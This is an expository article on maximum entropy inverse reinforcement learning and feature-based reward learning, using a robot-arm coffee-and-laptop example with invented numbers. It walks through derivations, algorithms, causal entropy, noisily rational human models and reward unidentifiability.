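# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and feature-based reward learning: recovering human preferences from demonstrations

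## Rewards, demonstrations and features

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from examples of what they do. It is one of a family of methods, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), that take recorded behaviour and return a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person would like them. A robot can then use that formula to plan in situations nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name Google Maps as the largest published IRL application they know of. Its route-preference function has 360 million parameters and draws on 110 million trips.

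The method works poorly when the person cares about something the formula has no term for. One remedy is to train a neural network on the raw data, in the hope that it learns the missing term. Another is to have the person first teach or name the relevant aspects of the task, then use demonstrations to learn how much each one matters. Researchers disagree about which remedy works better, and when.

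### A cup, a laptop and a person

A robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table, and a laptop is in the way. The laptop's owner, sitting to one side, wants the cup kept away from it, but the robot has no information about this preference. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example.

The *state* describes the scene at one instant, including the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the owner. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the movement to its end. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting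 states, a *reward* that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a complete Markov decision process, including its reward, and computes a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same process without the reward, plus *demonstrations*, which are trajectories that the robot arm's owner produces by guiding the arm by hand or steering it remotely.

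A *feature*, written φ, is a function of the state that measures one aspect of the task. Three are enough for the table: the cup's nearness to the laptop and its nearness to the owner, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a feature that equals 1 at every step and so counts time. The sum of a feature's values along a trajectory is its *feature count*, and Φ(τ) is the list of all the counts. The *reward weights*, θ, hold one number per feature and say how much, and in which direction, that feature matters to the person. The linear reward multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results:

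R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ)

Suppose the arm has two routes, one straight over the laptop and one that goes around it on the owner's side. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Laptop count | Owner count | Steps | Reward with θ = (−3, −1, −0.5) | Reward with θ = (−1, −3, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 0 | 10 | −23 | −11 |
| Detour | 1 | 4 | 14 | −14 | −20 |

The features are the same for both people, but the weights differ. An owner who worries about the laptop has weights like the first set and prefers the detour, while someone who hates having hot coffee near them has weights like the second and prefers the straight route.

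### Why infer a reward at all

The obvious alternative is to copy the demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, behaviour cloning, which treats demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a function from states to actions. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake puts the cup a few centimetres off any path the owner showed. The fitted function has little data there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger, and the arm drifts into states where it has no data at all. In one remedy, DAgger, the robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reached, and the robot retrains on the enlarged data. This requires more of the expert's time.

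Even a copy without such errors would go wrong if somebody moved the laptop. The copied policy links a place on the table with a swing to the left but doesn't record that the swing was to avoid the laptop, so the arm would keep swinging around an empty patch of table. A reward that penalises nearness to laptops would still apply after the move. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about copying in highway driving, where replaying an expert's path is useless because the traffic is different every time.

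Abbeel and Ng also compared reward learning with copying the expert, using a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 square regions. They gave about a tenth of the regions, chosen at random, a positive reward, and made 30 per cent of attempted moves fail and go in a random direction. Their reward-learning algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other programs, which learned a single pattern of action for each region, never reached the expert's level. The set-up favoured reward learning because the expert was optimal and the 64 features, one per region, covered everything the reward depended on. Unlike copying, reward learning also needs a planner that can turn any candidate reward into a good policy.

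### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting "a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They treated three cases. In the first, the observer knows the whole policy and there are few enough states to list a reward for each. In the second, the observer also knows the policy, but there can be infinitely many states, and the reward is a linear combination of given functions. In the third, which they call more realistic and which applies to the table, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

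All three cases share a difficulty that Ng and Russell call degeneracy, which means that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest example, in which every state earns the same reward and so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, picking one that separates the observed policy as much as possible from other policies.

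Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward is right. Let μ(π) be the expected feature counts of a policy π, that is, the average of Φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces, and let μ_E be the same average for the expert. (Abbeel and Ng discount later steps, which changes nothing in the argument.) If the reward is linear in the features, then

expected reward of π = E[θ · Φ(τ)] = θ · μ(π)

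|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, assuming the weights are scaled to length at most 1 and the feature counts are within ε of the expert's. The condition on π does not involve θ, so the result holds for every set of weights, including the unknown true one. A robot whose average laptop count, owner count and time all equal the owner's therefore does exactly as well as the owner, whatever the owner's weights are.

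To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. A mixture of the collected policies, which draws one at random at the start and follows it, then matches the expert's feature counts to within ε.

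The mixture shows that the guarantee depends on the reward being linear in the features. Suppose the owner always passes the laptop at a moderate distance, with a laptop count of 3. A robot that tosses a coin between a path with a count of 0 and one with a count of 6 has the same average, so the linear reward rates the two behaviors equally. An owner who considers even one close pass a catastrophe would not rate them equally. The remedy is a feature that rises steeply close to the laptop, but the guarantee doesn't show how to find one.

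The guarantee also does not extend to the weights, as a driving experiment by Abbeel and Ng illustrates. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm had 15 features, for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car ahead or behind. In one style, the driver kept to the right-hand verge and came back onto the road only to hit cars. The learned policy's average for the verge feature was 0.73, close to the driver's 0.71, but the learned weight on the right lane (0.0590) was slightly higher than the weight on the verge (0.0564). The weights on the distance features, which the paper does not print, may explain this. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", but that their theory provides no guarantees about them.

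### Which features, and how much

The robot has to know which features matter to the owner and how much weight each one gets. The algebra above deals only with the weights. Without the laptop feature, the detour in the table of routes is worse on both remaining features, since it takes longer and brings the cup closer to the owner. A robot that sees the owner demonstrate the detour can then explain it only by inferring that the owner likes slow deliveries or likes having the cup close.

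Abbeel and Ng assumed known features and left constructing and selecting them automatically as an important open problem. They pointed out that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward, but their bound on the number of demonstrations grows slightly faster than the number of features. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, at 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 2,900 demonstrations with three features and about 100,000 with 64. This is very pessimistic, since the grid experiment needed only a few demonstrations with 64 features. Still, the algorithm learned from fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng narrowed the features by telling it which regions carried any reward, without saying how much.

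Maximum entropy IRL models the probability of a demonstrated trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its reward. Bobu and colleagues class the original version, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, among the methods that rely on features a designer chooses by hand before the task begins. Later versions replace these features with a neural network that maps raw states to reward, so the same demonstrations must determine both the features and their weights. Bobu and colleagues doubt that this can be done from only a few demonstrations. They argue that a robot shown the detour once could just as well conclude that the owner likes the cup upright or likes curved paths.

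One feature-based method has the person teach each feature separately, then uses maximum entropy IRL to learn the weights from demonstrations. The feature-based and maximum entropy approaches therefore share most of their techniques, and the comparison between them concerns where the features come from.

### Three yardsticks

Experimenters score a learned reward in three ways. They can measure how close it is to the *true reward*, if they specified one in advance. They can let the robot plan with the learned reward and judge its behaviour, usually by the true reward. Or they can hold out some of the recorded behaviour and measure how much probability the fitted model assigns to it. Only this last measure needs no true reward, so it is the natural choice for recordings of real people, whose true reward nobody knows. Abbeel and Ng specified no true reward in their driving test, so they could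 compare feature counts but could not measure how well the car drove by the demonstrator's own standard.

A learned reward can be close to the true reward and still produce bad behaviour, because closeness is usually averaged over many states. The learned reward may be almost perfect across the table and wrong only in the small region above the laptop. If the quickest route for the cup runs through that region, the laptop is ruined despite the good average score. A reward can also be badly wrong in places and still produce good behaviour. For example, an error about a far corner of the table does no harm until a task takes the cup there. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that rewards consistent with the same demonstrations may call for different behaviour only in states the expert never visited.

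The scale of the weights affects held-out probability but not which route is best. With the first set of weights in the table, the detour beats the straight route by 9 points, so a maximum entropy model that considers only these two routes gives odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favor of the detour. If the owner takes the straight route on two days out of ten, the model assigns the choice on each of those days a probability of only about 1 in 8,000. Multiplying every weight by 0.15 lowers the odds to about 4 to 1, which fits the record well, and the robot still plans the same detour.

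High probability on held-out behaviour does not show that the reward is right, either. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under their choice model, this reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it has the person's expectations about where each action leads built into it. A swing to the left scores well because of what usually follows it with this arm on this table. If a different arm responds to the same command by moving somewhere else, the reward can predict choices that the person would not make. Testing on held-out trajectories from the old arm would not reveal this problem.

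## How maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward

Matching the owner's average feature counts is enough to do as well as the owner, but there are usually many ways to match them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that earlier methods gave no principled rule for choosing among these ways. They choose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the right feature counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Calculating this distribution also gives the reward weights.

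### Three paths and ten demonstrations

A smaller version of the coffee task can show the whole method. The arm can take three paths, and each path has two features, its length and its exposure to the laptop. The owner demonstrates the task ten times. These numbers are also invented.

| Path | Length | Laptop exposure | Times demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight over the laptop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
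| B, short detour | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| C, long detour | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The demonstrated averages, μ_E, are 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.1 for length and 0.1 for exposure. An observer who wants to predict the next trip needs a probability for each path, and these probabilities must give the same two averages. With three paths, only the probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 do so.

Real tasks have far more paths than features, so the averages leave a lot open. Add a fourth path, D, which mirrors B on the other side of a vase and has the same counts, (2, 0). B and D together must now get 0.7, but any split between them works. Ziebart and colleagues settle the split with the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution P is

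H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Among the splits that match the averages, 0.35 each has the highest entropy. In the words of Ziebart and colleagues, the resulting distribution is "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires".

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more formal reason. The maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected log loss when the true behaviour could be any that matches the averages. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to what happened, so an observer who puts the whole 0.7 on B and none on D has an infinite loss if the owner uses D.

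The even split does not reflect that the owner took B seven times and never took D. The two features have the same values for B and D, so the method cannot distinguish between them. If the owner is avoiding the vase, the robot is missing a feature, and no choice of weights on the existing two can represent that preference.

### From entropy to an exponential

The task is to maximise H(P) subject to two conditions: the feature counts must average to μ_E, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Lagrange's method adds each condition to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. Let θ hold the multipliers for the features, one per feature, and let λ be the multiplier for the sum:

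−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) Φ(τ) − μ_E) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · Φ(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · Φ(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · Φ(τ))

Z(θ) is the *partition function*, the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories. Entropy is strictly concave in P and the conditions are linear, so this solution is the only maximum.

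The derivation did not assume a reward, and the numbers in θ entered it as multipliers. But θ · Φ(τ) has the same form as the linear reward R(τ), so the method treats it as the reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7.

### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but leaves the values of θ to be found. The usual statistical answer is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

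L(θ) = θ · μ_E − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count under the model, Σ P(τ) Φ(τ), or μ(θ) for short. Hence

∇L(θ) = μ_E − μ(θ)

The gradient of L(θ) is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when they match, so the maximum likelihood weights are also the multipliers that satisfy the original condition. Substituting the exponential form into the Lagrangian confirms this, because the result is log Z(θ) − θ · μ_E, which equals −L(θ).

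The second derivative of L(θ) is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts. No combination of features can have a negative variance, so L(θ) curves downwards or is flat in every direction. This makes it concave, so an optimiser that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lower peak. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex, but they mean concave.) This argument applies only when the reward is linear in θ. If the reward is a neural network, a version of the gradient still applies, but the concavity and the link to entropy are lost.

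In the three-path example, zero weights make every path equally likely, with an average length of 2 and an average exposure of 0.33. The first gradient is therefore (2.1 − 2, 0.1 − 0.33), or (+0.10, −0.23). If each update adds the whole gradient to the weights, learning proceeds as follows.

| Updates | Weights for length and exposure | P(A), P(B), P(C) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (+0.10, −0.23) |
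| 1 | (0.10, −0.23) | 0.25, 0.35, 0.39 | (−0.04, −0.15) |
| 4 | (−0.06, −0.65) | 0.22, 0.40, 0.38 | (−0.06, −0.12) |
| At the end | (−1.25, −3.20) | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | (0, 0) |

The first update moves the length weight in the wrong direction because the owner's paths are slightly longer than the average path, which looks like a preference for longer paths. As the exposure weight increasingly accounts for the owner's avoidance of A, the length weight starts to depend mainly on the choice between B and C, and the length weight turns negative at the fourth update.

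The final weights are easy to check by hand. C is one unit longer than B and otherwise the same, and the owner chose C twice for every seven times they chose B, so the length weight is log(2/7), or −1.25. A is one unit shorter than B and one unit more exposed, and the owner chose A once for every seven times they chose B. So 1.25 plus the exposure weight must equal log(1/7), or −1.95, and the exposure weight is −3.20.

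The fit reproduces the three frequencies exactly because two weights are enough to set two free probabilities. In larger problems, the fit matches only the feature averages. The weights also depend on which paths the model counts as available. If path D is included, the same ten demonstrations give weights of about (−0.56, −1.81). The choice of paths matters in practice too. Ziebart and colleagues limited their model of taxi drivers to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, mainly to save computing time.

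Small samples can also keep a weight from settling on a finite value. If the owner had never chosen A, the demonstrated exposure would be zero while the model's stayed above zero, so every update would lower the exposure weight further, without end. One remedy is to require a match only within a margin of error. Ziebart and colleagues note, citing Dudík and Schapire, that this amounts to penalizing the absolute size of the weights, which keeps them finite.

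### The algorithm

Each update requires μ(θ), an average over all trajectories. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion action sequences, so listing them all is impractical. Ziebart and colleagues instead work state by state, because feature counts add up over states and the algorithm therefore needs only the expected number of visits to each one. For a deterministic task with a fixed number of steps, the procedure is as follows.

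1. *Backward pass.* Set Z(s) = exp(θ · φ(s)) for every final state. Then move back one step at a time, computing Z(s, a) = exp(θ · φ(s)) × Z(s′) for each action, where s′ is the state the action leads to, and adding over actions to get Z(s). This number is the sum of the exponentials of reward over all the ways to finish from s.
2. *Action probabilities.* Divide: P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
3. *Forward pass.* Put probability 1 on the starting state and push it forward, splitting it at each state according to the action probabilities. This gives the chance of being in each state at each step.
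4. *Expected counts.* Add these chances over the steps to get expected visits, multiply by the state's features, and add over states. The total is μ(θ).
5. *Weight update.* Add a small multiple of μ_E − μ(θ) to θ, and return to the backward pass until the gradient is close to zero.

Suppose the arm first chooses between A and a detour, and then, on the detour, between B and C. At the final weights, the exponentials of the rewards for A, B and C are about 0.012, 0.082 and 0.023. The backward pass adds the values for B and C to get 0.105 at the second fork, then adds A's 0.012 to get 0.117 at the start. The arm therefore takes the detour with probability 0.105/0.117, about 0.9. On the detour, it takes B with probability 0.082/0.105, about 0.78. The forward pass multiplies these probabilities and recovers 0.7 for B.

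### Label bias

Other probabilistic methods of the time assigned probabilities separately at each state, making an action's probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the reward of the best continuation after that action. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this compared paths only with others that branch off at the same fork. Suppose the three paths have equal rewards. At the first fork, A and the detour look equally good, so A gets a probability of 1/2, while B and C get 1/4 each. The maximum entropy model gives each path 1/3. This distortion in the earlier methods is called *label bias*, a term from research on labelling sequences. It means that two equally good paths can have different probabilities, and that the best path need not be the most likely one.

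The bias also affects the inferred weights. Fitting the fork-by-fork model to the ten demonstrations gives (−1.25, −3.45) if the first fork separates A from the detours, and (−1.39, −3.33) if it separates C from the other two paths. The owner's preferences are the same in both layouts, and maximum entropy gives (−1.25, −3.20) for both. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues add in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that fitting the fork-by-fork model is not a concave problem, so an optimiser can stop at a poor solution.

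We can tell only from recorded behaviour whether people weigh whole paths or decide one fork at a time. Someone who decides at each fork would produce the pattern that the fork-by-fork model predicts. The maximum entropy model also has its own distortion, as path D showed, because it gives additional probability to every near-copy of a path, whether or not a person would count it as a separate option.

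### When actions have uncertain results

The explanation so far assumed that each action has one certain result. If the cup may slip, the observer has to separate the effects of the person's choice from those of chance. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying the exponential of the reward by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. They offered the formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

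*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of how it fails elsewhere. A safe route always reaches the goal, for a reward of 1. A shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Ignoring discounting, the safe route gets a score of e, while the shortcut gets e/2 for reaching the goal and almost nothing for missing it. After dividing by the total, the formula gives the shortcut a probability of one third, nearly all of it on reaching the goal. Yet the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, and an agent who takes it cannot raise the chance of reaching the goal above one half.

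Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to one step of the backward pass. This step computes an action's value as its immediate reward plus log E[exp V(s′)], where V is the logarithm of Z and E averages over the possible next states. One excellent outcome dominates that average, however bad the others are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting optimism as an artifact of the inference. In reward learning, this optimism distorts the weights. The model treats the shortcut as attractive, so when a person sensibly refuses it every time, the fitted weights must include a spurious dislike to explain the refusals.

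Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity to maximise. The *causal entropy* of the actions A given the states S is

H(A‖S) = Σ H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1})

where the sum runs over the time steps. Each term measures the uncertainty about an action given only what has happened up to that moment, since the person cannot know how later chance events will turn out. The entropy of whole trajectories has a second part, which comes from the randomness of the world. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain results merely because they are uncertain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this part "bonus entropy", and the causal version leaves it out.

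Maximising causal entropy under the same feature-matching condition gives a different backward pass:

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The average over next states is now outside the exponential, so it includes the full loss from a disaster. In the example, the shortcut has a value of −49.5 and the safe route has a value of 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about 10⁻²². The middle line is a *soft maximum*, which is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy. The gradient is still the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected feature counts, and the worst-case guarantee on log loss still holds when the observer predicts each action from the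 past alone.

If each action has only one possible result, the average over next states disappears, V(s) equals log Z(s), and the two versions are the same, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. The 2008 formula can therefore be used for a robot arm that goes where its planner sends it. The causal version has become the standard when actions have random results, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to games with very large numbers of players.

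In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovers optimally, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. Maximum margin planning, a rival method, looks for weights under which the demonstrations beat every alternative by a clear margin. It produced a poor controller because no optimal flight had the feature counts of the noisy ones. The controller that was optimal for the causal-entropy weights had a lower true cost than the demonstrations. The test favoured the causal method because the features could express the true cost exactly and the demonstrator's errors were random.

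### What the re-examination corrected

Ziebart and colleagues reached their 2008 formula for random worlds by a heuristic argument. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) gave it a proper derivation in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let q(τ) be the product of the chance probabilities along a trajectory τ, including the probability of its starting state. Among all distributions that match the demonstrated feature counts, the one closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is proportional to q(τ) exp(θ · Φ(τ)), which is the 2008 formula. The formula is therefore the exact solution to a well-defined problem, but it is unchanged, so it still gives too much probability to lucky outcomes.

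Snoswell and colleagues also found an error in the published algorithm. In a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability, the forward pass gives each state an equal share of the visits, whatever the reward, and a real agent would also visit all states equally. Under the formula, however, trajectories that happen to pass through rewarding states are more probable, so those states must have more expected visits. The algorithm therefore did not follow the gradient of its own likelihood. A revised version from 2010 had the same fault, and Ziebart confirmed to Snoswell and colleagues that the published algorithms are approximate. Most implementations available online had copied these algorithms.

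For each state and time step, the corrected algorithm multiplies the total score of all partial trajectories that arrive there by the total score of all continuations from there, then divides by Z(θ). Snoswell and colleagues compared it with the older versions on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid with random transitions, using 50 demonstrations and 50 repetitions. They measured the value lost under the true reward when planning with the learned reward, summed over all states. The average loss was 55.2 for the corrected algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 revision. The corrected algorithm also gave the demonstrations a higher log-likelihood of −133, compared with −336 and −365 for the 2008 and 2010 versions respectively.

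This result comes from one small environment, and the gap may be a different size in others. Even the exact algorithm still had some error there as the number of demonstrations grew. Snoswell and colleagues traced this error to the optimal agent reaching the goal in only about 82 per cent of attempts. When they removed the failed attempts from the data, the error fell to zero, probably because a data set of successes resembles the over-lucky world that the formula describes.

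### The same formula as a model of a person

The entropy argument concerns what an observer should predict. Many researchers read the formula as a description of the person instead. On that reading, people choose better trajectories more often, but not always, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. This is the *noisily rational* model, or Boltzmann model, and it usually carries one more number:

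P(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ))

The *confidence parameter*, β, sets how closely behaviour is expected to follow the modelled reward. With the rewards from the three-path example, β has the following effect.

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.974 | 0.023 |

When β is zero, the reward has no influence, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best path. An observer cannot separate β from the scale of the weights using demonstrations alone, because only their product enters the formula. An owner with β = 2 and weights half as large behaves the same as one with β = 1 and the original weights. Most maximum entropy methods therefore set β to 1, so the learned weights include its effect. An observer can estimate β only if the scale of the weights is fixed in some other way.

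The two readings support different conclusions. A robot that reproduces the fitted distribution matches the owner's average feature counts, however the owner makes decisions. A robot that plans with the weights takes B every time and treats the owner's three other trips as mistakes. That is an improvement if they were mistakes, but the owner may have taken A because the laptop was closed that day. The reasons Ziebart and colleagues give for why behaviour looks random include information the observer lacks and real randomness in how people decide. The noisily rational model attributes all the apparent randomness to error.

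### People who err in one direction

Collecting many demonstrations averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the owner sits in a low chair, from which the cup looks closer to the laptop than it is, and so always chooses the long detour. Ten thousand demonstrations would only strengthen the robot's inference that the owner likes long paths.

Reward models for language models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue that a single fixed β in these models treats every departure from the reward as the same kind of noise, whereas cognitive biases are systematic and arise in particular situations. They keep the Boltzmann model but give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and β falls towards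 zero as that estimate rises, so suspect choices count for less. When three out of four training labels favoured the biased answer, the resulting model chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the ordinary way.

The method worked because a quarter of the labels were still sound. Lowering β makes a choice less informative but does not reveal what the person would have chosen without the bias, so it could not help with an owner who errs on every trip. Horter and colleagues calibrated the bias detector using questions with known correct answers, but there is no known correct answer for how far a cup should stay from a laptop. They say the idea could extend to demonstrations, though they tested it only on pairwise choices.

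Another response is to model the source of the error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats some irrational behaviour as sensible action by someone with an imperfect memory, and infers the state of that memory along with the other unknowns. Under this model, an owner who steers around the spot where the laptop stood yesterday has an outdated belief rather than a strange preference. The method also assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world responds to actions, and the paper expresses doubt that its memory model is rich enough for realistic people. If the assumed source of error is wrong, the method will misattribute some of the error to the reward, as the simpler model does.

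### People who are still learning

Maximum entropy IRL treats all ten demonstrations as draws from one fixed distribution, so it ignores their order. But the owner may have taken path A on the first day, before noticing how close the cup came to the keyboard. The exposure weight is −3.20 with that trip in the data but has no finite value without it.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about the preferences of a learner who improves over time. They first assume only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall against the best strategy shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the best action in each situation by copying what the learner did there last time. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better that action is, because for any method there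 is some no-regret learner for which the average error in the estimated reward never shrinks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues next assume a Boltzmann learner, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is a running estimate that approaches the action's true reward. The observer can fit a reward to the observed action frequencies, and its average error does shrink to zero, provided that β and the overall level of the rewards are known. They leave some other guarantees for this learner as conjectures. All their results are theorems about idealised learners, and they use no human data.

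A no-regret learner may eventually stop making mistakes, whereas a Boltzmann learner with a fixed β keeps making them at a rate that depends on how much reward they lose. In the three-path example, the seven trips along B show only that B is best, so the sizes of the two weights come entirely from the single trip along A and the two along C. These weights measure the owner's preferences only if the owner departs from the best path as the Boltzmann model assumes.

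## Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the owner departs from the best path exactly as the Boltzmann model assumes, and the robot has every feature it needs and can watch an unlimited number of trips. The robot can then learn the probability of every action in every state the owner reaches. Several rewards may still produce those same probabilities, and the robot cannot tell which one is the owner's by watching more trips of the same kind.

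### The zero reward and constant shifts

Like any constant reward, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this is true only if an optimal person may never take some optimal actions. If the observer assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes, an owner who never crosses the laptop must think that path worse, which rules out the zero reward.

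Maximum entropy IRL also rules out zero weights, because they would make A, B and C equally likely and the owner mostly took B. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the standard example of a constant reward has given the false impression that no reward can ever be recovered.

Adding the same number to the reward of every step doesn't change the trajectories' probabilities if they all have the same number of steps. Each total rises by the same amount, and the change cancels when the model divides by Z. The same holds for tasks that never end. If trajectories differ in length, however, their relative probabilities change. In the three-path example, adding 1 per unit of length changes the length weight from −1.25 to −0.25, which makes C 0.78 times as likely as B instead of 0.29 times.

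### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a much larger family of reward changes that leave the best behaviour unchanged. The paper studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards so that an agent learns faster. A poorly chosen extra reward can change which behaviour is best. For example, if the arm earns 5 points whenever the cup enters a spot near its destination, it can collect points forever by moving the cup in and out.

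The safe method gives each state s a number ψ(s), called its potential, and rewards only changes in potential. With γ for the discount factor and s′ for the next state, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

Over a trajectory of T steps, the added terms come to

Σ γᵗ [γψ(sₜ₊₁) − ψ(sₜ)] = γᵀψ(s_T) − ψ(s₀)

Along a trajectory, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total reward of every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, −ψ(s₀). In a deterministic task, the maximum entropy probabilities of these trajectories therefore also stay the same.

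The table illustrates this for the three paths, using the fitted weights (−1.25 for length, −3.20 for exposure) and ignoring discounting. It places the fork between B and C one unit of length into the detour. The potential is −5 at the fork and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, start to destination | −4.45 | 0 | −4.45 |
| Start to fork | −1.25 | −5 | −6.25 |
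| B, fork to destination | −1.25 | +5 | +3.75 |
| C, fork to destination | −2.50 | +5 | +2.50 |

The totals for A, B and C are −4.45, −2.50 and −3.75 in both columns, so both rewards predict the owner's frequencies of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. This holds even though the shaped reward seems to describe someone who hates bringing the cup to the fork and enjoys taking it away.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse: without further assumptions about the task, any reward change other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best.

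### What the maximum entropy assumption settles

An observer who sees the owner take B every time might assume only that B is optimal. B is at least as good as C if the length weight is zero or negative, and at least as good as A if the exposure weight is no higher than the length weight. Infinitely many pairs of weights meet both conditions. The maximum entropy fit gave a single pair because it also used how often the owner took each path.

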